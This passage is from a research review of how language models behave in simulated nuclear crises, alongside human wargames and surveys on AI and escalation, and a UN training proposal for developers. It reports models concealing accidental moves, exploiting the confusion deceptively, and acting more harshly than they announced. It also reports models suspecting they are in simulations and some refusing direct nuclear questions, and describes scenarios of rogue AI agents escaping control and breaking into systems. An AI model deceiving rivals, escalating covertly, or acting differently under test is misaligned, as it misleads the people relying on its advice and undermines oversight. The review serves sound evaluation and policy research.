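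The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the work of the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. It ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protest, sanctions and conventional war to nuclear attacks on cities. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced a move and then chose one. The choice did not have to match the announcement, so a model could announce restraint and then attack. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

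Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, which included announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, of replacing it with a move one to three rungs harsher. The program told the model whose move it had replaced, but the rival saw only the harsher move, which is close to the basic sequence in the theory of accidental escalation.

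Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86%), with 46 in all. That frequency comes mostly from the rule. If a game has 20 nuclear-level moves and each carries a 10% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one is 88%. Payne chose the risks, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often real accidents happen.

No model ever told its rival that a move was unintended, although the models could have done so and their instructions prompted them to consider it. Some tried to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and added, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception". The rivals mistook accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

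That may be unfair to the models. When Claude acted at the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had announced (in 60% to 70% of cases on the middle and upper rungs), and accidents could explain only a minority of these cases. A rival that assumed Claude had overshot deliberately would usually have been right. The game also gave models no way to back up an admission, such as handing over logs or inviting inspectors, which partly explains their silence. Even so, it is striking that no model admitted to any of the 46 accidents.

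Accidents also produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. In one game it chose a "final nuclear warning", one rung below all-out war, where any accident would lead to all-out war. In the other it chose a campaign of several smaller nuclear strikes, three rungs below, and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule pushed both moves to the top of the ladder. GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war, but it chose moves that an accident could turn into one, which is brinkmanship much as Schelling described it. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once, and Claude never reached it.

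No model chose any of the eight options that Payne classed as concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which models chose 45 times, or in about 7% of moves. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". But a government that pulled back all its forces in the middle of a crisis would be making a considerable concession, even though the escalation ladder didn't class it as one. The side that stayed lower on the ladder also lost territory under the scoring rules, and some of the briefings added to the pressure to escalate. One said that backing down would make allies defect, and another said that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

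Nuclear threats did not work well either. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after nuclear-level moves, and 14% or 18% of the time (Payne gives two counts) after the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Backing down here means choosing a lower rung on the next turn, which is much less than giving in.

The most useful result for anyone testing models is that GPT-5.2 would have seemed almost harmless if it had played only games without deadlines. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover". Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, some of which involved the overthrow of the government or an imminent nuclear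 attack, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Twenty-one games are too few to establish reliable rates. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models many single questions instead of having them play long two-player games. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government.

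Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate. Three other sets of 25 cover whether to build nuclear weapons, how hard to try to stop another state from building them, and whether to cooperate on arms control. The researchers varied which country makes the decision and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

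In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude never did. Gemini had the highest rate of recommending nuclear use, at 1.9%, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of answers.

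Models that were cautious about escalation were not always cautious on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Almost every model advised against building nuclear weapons almost every time.

The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next, which an official who asked only once would not see. Answers matched across all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

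*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) had already found similar instability when models gave advice in their own words. The study used a version of the Taiwan game and scored how much pairs of answers differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. For comparison, swapping words for synonyms scored 0.08 on average and changing the meaning scored 0.37. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first recommended withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now, and the second recommended spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences. The score does not measure how dangerous the advice was, and both answers also recommended diplomacy.

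The five models in that study became more consistent after an American ship in the scenario misfired and caused Chinese casualties, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer sensible responses. But rewording a prompt without changing its meaning still altered the advice, even with the randomness turned off, which is Elbaum and Panter's simplest remedy. Two officers who phrase the same question differently could therefore still get different answers.

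In the benchmark, the country affected the results more than the wording did. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when North Korea was making the decision, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise the same. Seven of the eight models had their highest rate with North Korea. These differences could reflect prejudice absorbed from English-language news or a fair reading of policy, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't separate the two explanations. The distinction matters to a government trying to predict an opponent, because a model that tends to predict nuclear threats from North Korea may classify an ambiguous missile test as one.

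Jensen and colleagues also tried sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These increased the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Payne found a much larger effect when GPT-5.2 faced a deadline, but a dozen turns of losing ground also put much more pressure on a model than a sentence in a single question.

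### Newer models, and the same model in different tests

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models, including slightly newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a board game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, its enemy could not retaliate, and launching them won the game immediately. In one version, Alpha was certain to win anyway, so a launch served almost no purpose.

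Even in that version, GPT-5.2 recommended launching in every English run. Opus never did, and Sonnet did in 40% of runs. When Touchent put the same question to Sonnet in Japanese, its rate fell to zero. In a version where neither side was ahead, it fell from 93% to 17%. Telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese produced most of the effect even when the question was in English. Its Japanese reasoning more often included moral consequences and the loss of millions of lives, which were not in the prompt. Five other models launched in most cases in every language. Developers who test only in English could therefore miss both dangers and safeguards.

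GPT-5.2 appears in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state against a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with limited time to win | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
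| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear power in a game that a launch wins | 93–100% of answers |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since a game contains many moves and the studies used different settings. But no plausible adjustment would turn 2% into 93%. An estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons therefore means little without a description of the scenario.

None of these studies covers later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Mythos 5. Some findings may already be out of date, because versions of the same product can differ greatly. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 was among the most aggressive models and GPT-4 among the least.

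### From the game to the world

Models may behave differently in a real crisis, partly because they may not believe the simulated one is real. Touchent told the models that they were in an academic simulation, because several of them, especially Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues concealed the simulation, but newer models may be harder to fool. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute by putting models in simulated environments. Most of the models considered whether the internet services they had reached were simulated, and did so in the majority of their runs. A model may behave worse than it would in a real situation if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it recognises a safety test, so researchers can't easily correct for the effect.

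The games also reward aggression. Touchent's models were told to win, and a launch always won. Payne's had to escalate to gain ground. Real leaders have to live with the casualties, the fallout and the next election, none of which counted in the games. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests models on choosing military targets, warns that a simulation's level of abstraction can affect how much moral judgement enters into it. The problem is older than language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research on early American military wargames, in which replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but nuclear use more common.

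A fixed list of options may force a model into a choice it would not otherwise make. Jensen and colleagues tested this by rerunning a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. They chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, always proposing cooperation with conditions, which the original list had not offered. The list may therefore have made the models look more hostile to arms control than they were. It seems to have distorted the escalation results less, and Shrivastava and colleagues found instability without using a list.

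Most of these studies also lack a human comparison. Experts, too, might disagree with each other on more than half of the benchmark's escalation scenarios, or change their own answers if asked five times. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) is an attempt to fill part of this gap by comparing models' choices and arguments with those of people in crisis training exercises.

Finally, the games have limited value as forecasts of what an AI commander would do, because no government has said that it will let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of that decision. Payne agrees that "no one proposes" handing it to a model.

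### Advice that reaches leaders

A language model can influence a crisis even when people make all the decisions. Elbaum and Panter, who favour military use of language models, imagine a staff officer at the American headquarters in Europe who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer tidies up the answer and passes it to the commander, who is free to choose among the options but may never learn what the model left out.

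If models rarely suggested concessions, as in Payne's game, leaders who relied on them would see fewer ways to back down. Several models in the benchmark often recommended no escalation when that was an option, which is some reassurance. But models suggested nuclear threats much more readily than nuclear use, and a leader who would reject a nuclear strike might seriously consider threatening one. Jensen and colleagues worry that such advice could make nuclear threats seem more normal.

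*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) had models assess the 2026 Middle East conflict as it unfolded, using only the information available at each point. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving several parties. Leaders most need advice on politically ambiguous questions, such as whether a rival's AI system attacked on purpose.

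Inconsistent advice could also do less obvious harm. Two agencies might ask the same model about the same incident, get different recommendations, and each treat its own as independent confirmation of what it already believed. Automation bias would make this worse. But the inconsistency could be useful if officials could see it. A system that asked the model the same question five times and displayed all five answers would alert users when the recommendations were close to random.

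None of these studies measured whether leaders would follow the models' advice. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of cases may be dangerous, but only if officials defer to it.

### What a developer could learn before release

A developer can't know whether a nuclear threat is the right response to an invented crisis, and the experts who wrote the scenarios don't claim to know either. But developers can still recognise some faults. A model's advice shouldn't switch between nuclear and non-nuclear options when the same question is repeated, or depend on whether the user writes in English or Japanese.

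Finding rare faults takes many runs. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred times, five runs have only about a 5% chance of revealing it, and a developer who wants a 95% chance needs about 300. The developer would also have to vary the deadlines, countries and languages, since these all affect the results, and repeat the tests for each new version of the model. A company that already runs large automated evaluations should be able to afford this.

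The most relevant tests for accidental escalation would build on Payne's accident rule. Developers could give one model clear evidence that its own side's system had malfunctioned, plus logs it could share, and see whether it recommended telling the other side. They could give another model only the victim's view and see whether it mentioned an accident as a possible explanation, and what evidence it asked for. Payne's results suggest that some models would do badly on both tests. If so, developers could try to improve those models through training or better default instructions, much as Elbaum and Panter did with a few words.

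Passing a test would not make a model safe for a ministry to use, because the ministry may add its own instructions, secret documents and software tools, any of which could change the model's advice. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system as well as the model. The developer often can't test the complete system, because the armed forces may not reveal how they have set it up.

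## Studies of people: experiments, surveys and crisis games

Researchers have used experiments, surveys and crisis games to study whether people act on a language model's advice in a crisis, and how they respond when another country's machine causes damage or when somebody destroys one of their own country's machines. The results seem to conflict. In some studies people react more calmly when a machine is involved, while in others machines make escalation faster or more likely. One reason is that the machines' roles differ widely. In one study an enemy shoots down a drone, in another autonomous systems do the fighting, and in a third a computer is set up to launch nuclear weapons.

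### Deferring to the machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured automation bias with a task that air defence crews perform. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They then usually received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised the source of the advice, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it.

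Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Advice that is right half the time agrees with a person's first answer about half the time, whatever that answer was. So if people switched only when the adviser contradicted them, they switched in nearly half of those cases. They had little reason to trust their own judgment, since in practice rounds without a time limit they had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing.

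The AI's influence depended on how much people already knew about AI. Participants with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience switched after the AI's advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their grasp of it.

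The upper end of that curve is uncertain because few participants had much expertise, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI completely correctly. Switching was sometimes right, because half the advice was good. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that improved their answers rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. If the curve is right, a short introduction to AI might make people more deferential before further learning made them less so. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, so they did not test the effect of teaching.

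Participants followed a well-trained human more often than a well-tested AI, but they followed an AI still in testing more often than a human still in training. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the switching rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. Warning users that a system is experimental may therefore not make them much more careful.

### Losing a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did nothing visible in return. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explained the difference in response.

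The 28 players had military experience and formed seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

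None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three of the other teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. One team's consensus was "We are not going to war over a Predator." In one of the other teams, an army colonel announced that the gloves were off. If the crew made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that none of those three would be a drone team.

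Lin-Greenberg then put a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They favoured harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot survived. President Trump reasoned similarly in 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike, and Trump said it would have made a big difference if somebody had been aboard.

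Drones don't necessarily make crises safer overall. Leaders are more willing to send drones than crews into dangerous places, and another of Lin-Greenberg's games supports the idea that states will shoot down drones more readily if they expect no retaliation. Having more incidents that are each less dangerous could raise or lower the total risk. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder". Repeated losses could also exhaust a government's patience, especially if it had few drones to begin with.

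A bigger obstacle to applying these results to AI errors is that the drones in the games did no harm, and a state that lost one lost only equipment. If a rival's drone malfunctions and kills a state's citizens, that state has suffered the kind of loss that led teams whose crew had died to recommend strikes.

### Autonomous systems in combat

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This resembles brinkmanship, because a commander who gives a machine more autonomy is making a threat partly by giving up control. If the other side misreads the signal, people have less time to correct the mistake.

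RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's signals that it wants to de-escalate. It also thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Lin-Greenberg's results. If an attacker expects a muted response to the loss of a drone, a drone will deter it less than a crewed ship would.

A single exploratory game can show how machine speed might cause a crisis to escalate, but not how often it would. Unlike Lin-Greenberg's paired games, it also can't show what would have happened in the same crisis without autonomous systems.

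### Not knowing who attacked

In spring 2025 RAND began a series of exercises about a cyberattack that turned out to be the work of AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs with 50 players in total. Only 17 were current or former US officials, 11 of them in the same run. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

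The players acted as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the scenario for the first half of the exercise, somebody had attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Players in all four runs argued about who was responsible. They considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent, but Smith and colleagues don't report that the players agreed on a culprit.

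The best responses to these suspects were incompatible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help to secure networks and stop the agent spreading. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, which is worrying when they don't yet know whom to act against. But their interest in military action may have come partly from the exercise, in which the government was already considering military options against the suspected states.

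In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. The players had no quick way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or deliberate. They wanted a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, a plan for shutting down machines owned by private companies, and communications that the agents could not have compromised. Players in every run thought a back channel to China about rogue AI would help and should be set up before a crisis. They identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military command networks and isolating suspect data centres.

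*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in the exercises had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

Survey experiments give a better idea of how the public would react. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites research in which people were less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack with the same effects, but supported retaliation when a cyberattack caused casualties. In one of these experiments, 2,000 Americans recruited online read about a Russian cyberattack that either emptied bank accounts or caused nuclear meltdowns that killed hundreds or thousands of people. The deadly version raised support for airstrikes by about 32 percentage points, though a nuclear meltdown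 is frightening for reasons besides the deaths.

The same experiment varied the evidence against Russia. Support for each form of retaliation (airstrikes, sanctions and a cyberattack) rose by about 6 points when both American political parties accepted the intelligence agencies' assessment. But it made no clear difference whether Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" responsible. A careful analyst would treat those two cases very differently, but the public may not, or may have read the two phrases as meaning much the same thing.

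The experiment in *Responding to Uncertainty* itself suggests the opposite. The paper argues that support for retaliation depends more on how certain the attribution is and when it is made than on the type of attack or the damage it causes. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) adds that when people don't know who was responsible, they rely on their existing opinion of the suspected country. An accident involving a disliked country's AI company would therefore probably look more hostile than the same accident involving an ally's.

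There is more agreement about the effect of deaths. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people in several countries television reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks, and found that support for retaliation depended on whether the attack was lethal. People also seem to want a response that matches the offence. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans supported answering a cyberattack with a cyberattack.

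### Whom people blame

A government may find it easier to accept an incident as an accident if its citizens blame a machine, its operator or a company rather than a foreign state. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much control humans had over a military system. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone operator less if the system was more autonomous. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

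Some of the blame that operators escape may fall on the company that made the system. In August 2026, after reports that AI systems under test had broken into outside organisations' computers, the polling company YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for such incidents. Of those asked, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered.

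In the same poll, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing. Only 24% favoured self-regulation and voluntary codes. The British public mostly sees these incidents as failures of companies rather than of individual engineers. Opinion polls can't establish which view is correct, but a training programme alone would probably not satisfy these respondents.

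Neither study shows whom people would blame if a foreign system harmed their own country, the question that matters most for relations between states. Zwald and colleagues studied how people blame a military operator, and YouGov did not ask about a hostile country. Britons might be less likely to blame only the company if it were Russian.

People in different countries seem to have similar objections to autonomous weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, where the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country. A government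 that blamed a fatal mistake on a machine acting alone might therefore be admitting to something that foreigners find even less acceptable than human error.

### Putting a computer in charge of the threat

A nuclear threat might be easier to believe if a computer controlled the launch, since no leader would have to make the suicidal choice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in *Delegating Destruction*. Their scenario is set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin would make the final decision to launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

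In the first study, 800 British adults put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher when a computer was in charge than when Putin kept control. With the computer in charge, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported defying it, depending on the version.

Schwartz and Horowitz worried that their wording had made the contrast too stark, so they softened it for a second study of about 1,060 members of the public and a third of 117 members of parliament. Across the three studies, they found "somewhat inconsistent" evidence that automation makes threats more credible or effective. The scenario also made the threat easier to believe, because British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was switched on, which a real government might not be able to find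 out.

If automated threats work, they could prevent fighting in the short run by making the other side back down. But they would do so by increasing the danger that a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and in this scenario they would reward the aggressor. Some players are drawn to automation for a different reason, the fear that command and control will break down completely. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Jacquelyn Schneider has run many crisis games in which players had this fear, and surprisingly often they wanted to let algorithms decide whether to launch a nuclear counterstrike. The players had little time and did not have to explain how such a system would work, so their choices are better evidence of what tempted them than of what a government would build.

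### Why machines calm some crises and inflame others

| Study | Who took part | The machine's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 players with military experience, plus 158 officers | An enemy shot it down | Milder retaliation than for a crewed aircraft |
| RAND, 2020 | Players in one wargame | It fought at machine speed | Inadvertent escalation |
| Smith and colleagues | 50 officials and analysts | It attacked, and nobody knew whose it was | Incompatible plans for responding |
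| Schwartz and Horowitz | About 1,860 members of the public and 117 MPs | It controlled a nuclear launch | Some evidence of more credible and effective threats |

Whether machines prevented or caused deaths probably explains much of the difference. In Lin-Greenberg's scenario, machines eased the crisis because they replaced people who would otherwise have died. They could not have that effect in RAND's cyber exercise, because there the machines killed people.

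Time and information also matter. Lin-Greenberg's teams knew who had fired and had half an hour to discuss what to do. In the 2020 game, autonomous systems acted too quickly for such discussion. In the 2025 exercise, the players had time to talk but did not know who had attacked them. If an AI error damages only data or equipment, and the victim can trace it while there is still time to talk, it should therefore be fairly easy to contain. The breach at Hugging Face was roughly like this. A fatal error of unknown origin during a crisis would be much more dangerous.

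This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tests it directly. In a direct test, researchers would tell some players that a foreign operator had killed people by mistake and others that a foreign machine had, and would vary how long the players had to respond. CSIS used a suitable design in early 2023, when it ran crisis games as a randomised trial with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, but it varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI instead.

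### Stand-ins for leaders

Few of the people in these studies have made decisions in an international crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz defend using public samples by citing a review of 162 paired experiments, in which political elites and the public generally responded to changes in a scenario in the same way. But other research has found large gaps between the two groups in their overall willingness to use nuclear weapons. A survey may therefore show that deaths increase support for retaliation without showing whether a cabinet would order it.

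Horowitz and Kahn argue instead that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, so leaders' views hardly matter for that task. That is reasonable, but air defence crews train for this task, and the survey's participants could hardly do it. Crews might trust themselves more and the machine less, although the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned from their training to trust the system.

Surveys also question people one at a time, while leaders usually decide in groups. In one of Lin-Greenberg's teams, an air force officer argued for moving forces into position before using any weapons. An army officer wanted to hit an entire company of missile sites or the enemy's command centre. The team settled on striking a single missile site, a compromise that would be hard to predict from the members' separate questionnaire answers.

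Expert players are scarce, so some researchers have gotten larger samples by using students and online gamers, who usually play without face-to-face discussion. Lin-Greenberg's officers had relevant experience but not the political worries of a president. All players know that nobody will die, which may make them more willing to take risks.

Public opinion matters because leaders answer to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. A leader who thinks an AI incident was an accident may still face demands for revenge, particularly if people have died and the suspect is already unpopular.

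The games with experienced players were also overwhelmingly American in outlook, so they provide little evidence of how officials in Beijing or Moscow would interpret an American company's claim that its system had malfunctioned.

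## The training proposal and the consultations behind it

Between 2022 and 2025, the SIPRI and UN staff behind the training project held 24 events with people who build, study or regulate AI. Boulanin and colleagues list seven dialogues among experts from different fields, two public panels, six closed roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students and four roundtables with professors. More than 200 experts contributed to the project.

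The organisers were promoting their training while they gathered evidence, and the EU had already chosen education as the remedy in the decision that funded the events. So although the consultations are good evidence of what developers don't know and find difficult, they are much weaker evidence that teaching developers would do more for peace than some other use of the money.

### What worried the experts

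In a series of dialogues, the organisers asked invited participants from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate their concern about three kinds of AI misuse from 0 to 5, and nobody gave a score below 2.

| Kind of misuse | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, such as surveillance, deception and persuasion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4.9 |
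| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.4 |
| Physical attacks | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3.7 |

Only one of the 14 people who rated physical attacks gave them the top score, but nine gave them a 4, so the group was still concerned about them.

Nine of 14 experts thought generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, had introduced new threats in cyberspace rather than mainly changing old ones. Eight of 15 thought so for politics, and three of 11 for physical attacks. Some experts were therefore very worried about political misuse but did not think AI had made it a new kind of problem.

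Fifteen people are too few to establish much. Even in a random sample of the world's experts, nine top scores out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths. This group was not random, since the organisers chose whom to invite and the invitees chose whether to come. The ratings also measure concern, which can differ from harm. Boulanin and colleagues write that AI did not seem to have a dramatic effect on the many elections of 2024, although they partly credit precautions by companies and governments.

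The experts gave their ratings before the summer of 2026, when AI models under test broke into outside companies' systems. A panel today might worry more about cyberattacks. The ratings can't support the claim that AI errors endanger peace, because the experts were asked only about misuse, and in discussion they were much more divided about accidents and AI's wider effects on society. A new panel would need a different question to test that claim.

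Boulanin and colleagues noticed that the experts' judgments depended on their professions, a pattern they call familiarity bias. AI specialists tended to stress what a new system could do for an attacker, while specialists in the threatened field compared it with earlier technologies and saw less of a change. The same split appears in the literature on biological weapons. AI researchers fear that chatbots will make the necessary knowledge easier to get. Biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs money, skill and intent, and that such weapons were difficult and expensive for past state programmes to produce.

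Experts from the Global North were more likely to raise loss of control or mass unemployment, while experts who came from or studied the Global South were more likely to raise inequality and environmental damage that AI is already causing.

This complicates a plan to have developers assess their own work. If AI specialists overestimate what their systems add to an attacker's abilities, a group of them will agree with each other and still be wrong, so the method needs outsiders. The organisers presumably have a familiarity bias too, since people who work on arms control are likely to see arms control problems.

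### What students, professors and small firms lacked

The organisers found that AI students and small companies often lacked the vocabulary to connect their work with international security. A student might know that a tracking algorithm could follow a person but not know what diplomats mean by escalation, or which government office to warn. Boulanin and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. It comes from interviews and workshops, not a representative sample.

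Doctoral students reasonably complained that it took a lot of imagination to think of harmful uses for theoretical work. A new proof about how fast an algorithm learns could be used in thousands of products, and its author can't usefully list them all. Applied work is easier to assess because it is closer to a product.

Professors of robotics and AI told the organisers that universities gave researchers few means or incentives to think about misuse. Large universities often have review boards that can advise on ethics or export controls, but researchers usually have to seek that advice themselves. Junior researchers often don't know that they can consult these boards, or that they are sometimes required to.

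Small and medium-sized companies said that dual use was rarely a top priority and that they had no staff to deal with it. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. A company of ten people would probably make more use of a two-page checklist than of a course on international relations.

### The method

The project's main teaching text, the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025), appeared in July 2025. It is meant to give AI practitioners the basic knowledge they need to understand, evaluate and reduce the risk that irresponsible people will divert or misuse civilian AI. The practical part, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), is a 21-page how-to guide.

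Lecturers can also use the project's model slides, which divide the course into three sessions. In the first, students learn how AI can affect peace and security, and groups of four or five spend 15 minutes finding examples. The second covers who governs AI and what developers can contribute. In the third, students assess a risk themselves in three steps.

| Step | Main questions | Tools |
|---|---|---|
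| Map the risk | What could go wrong? How likely is it, and who would suffer? | Red-teaming, fault trees, fishbone diagrams, the Delphi technique |
| Judge the risk | Is it tolerable, and what can anyone do about it? | Risk matrix, discussion with outsiders |
| Intervene | What can I do myself, and when should I pass the problem to somebody else? | Technical changes, limits on release, warnings to colleagues or officials |

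In red-teaming, people play the attacker and look for ways to abuse a system. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works backwards through what would have to happen first. A fishbone diagram sorts possible causes into branches, such as equipment, people and procedures. In the Delphi technique, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own, so that the most senior person doesn't decide the outcome by speaking first.

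Students are supposed to repeat these questions throughout research, development and deployment, because the answers change. According to the slides, they should consider during research whether the work could be misused and what makes misuse easy or difficult. They should also consider whether a risk comes from a development decision, such as adding a feature, or a diffusion decision, such as posting the code online. This distinction is useful because a researcher who can't remove a dangerous feature without ruining the project may still be able to choose who gets the work.

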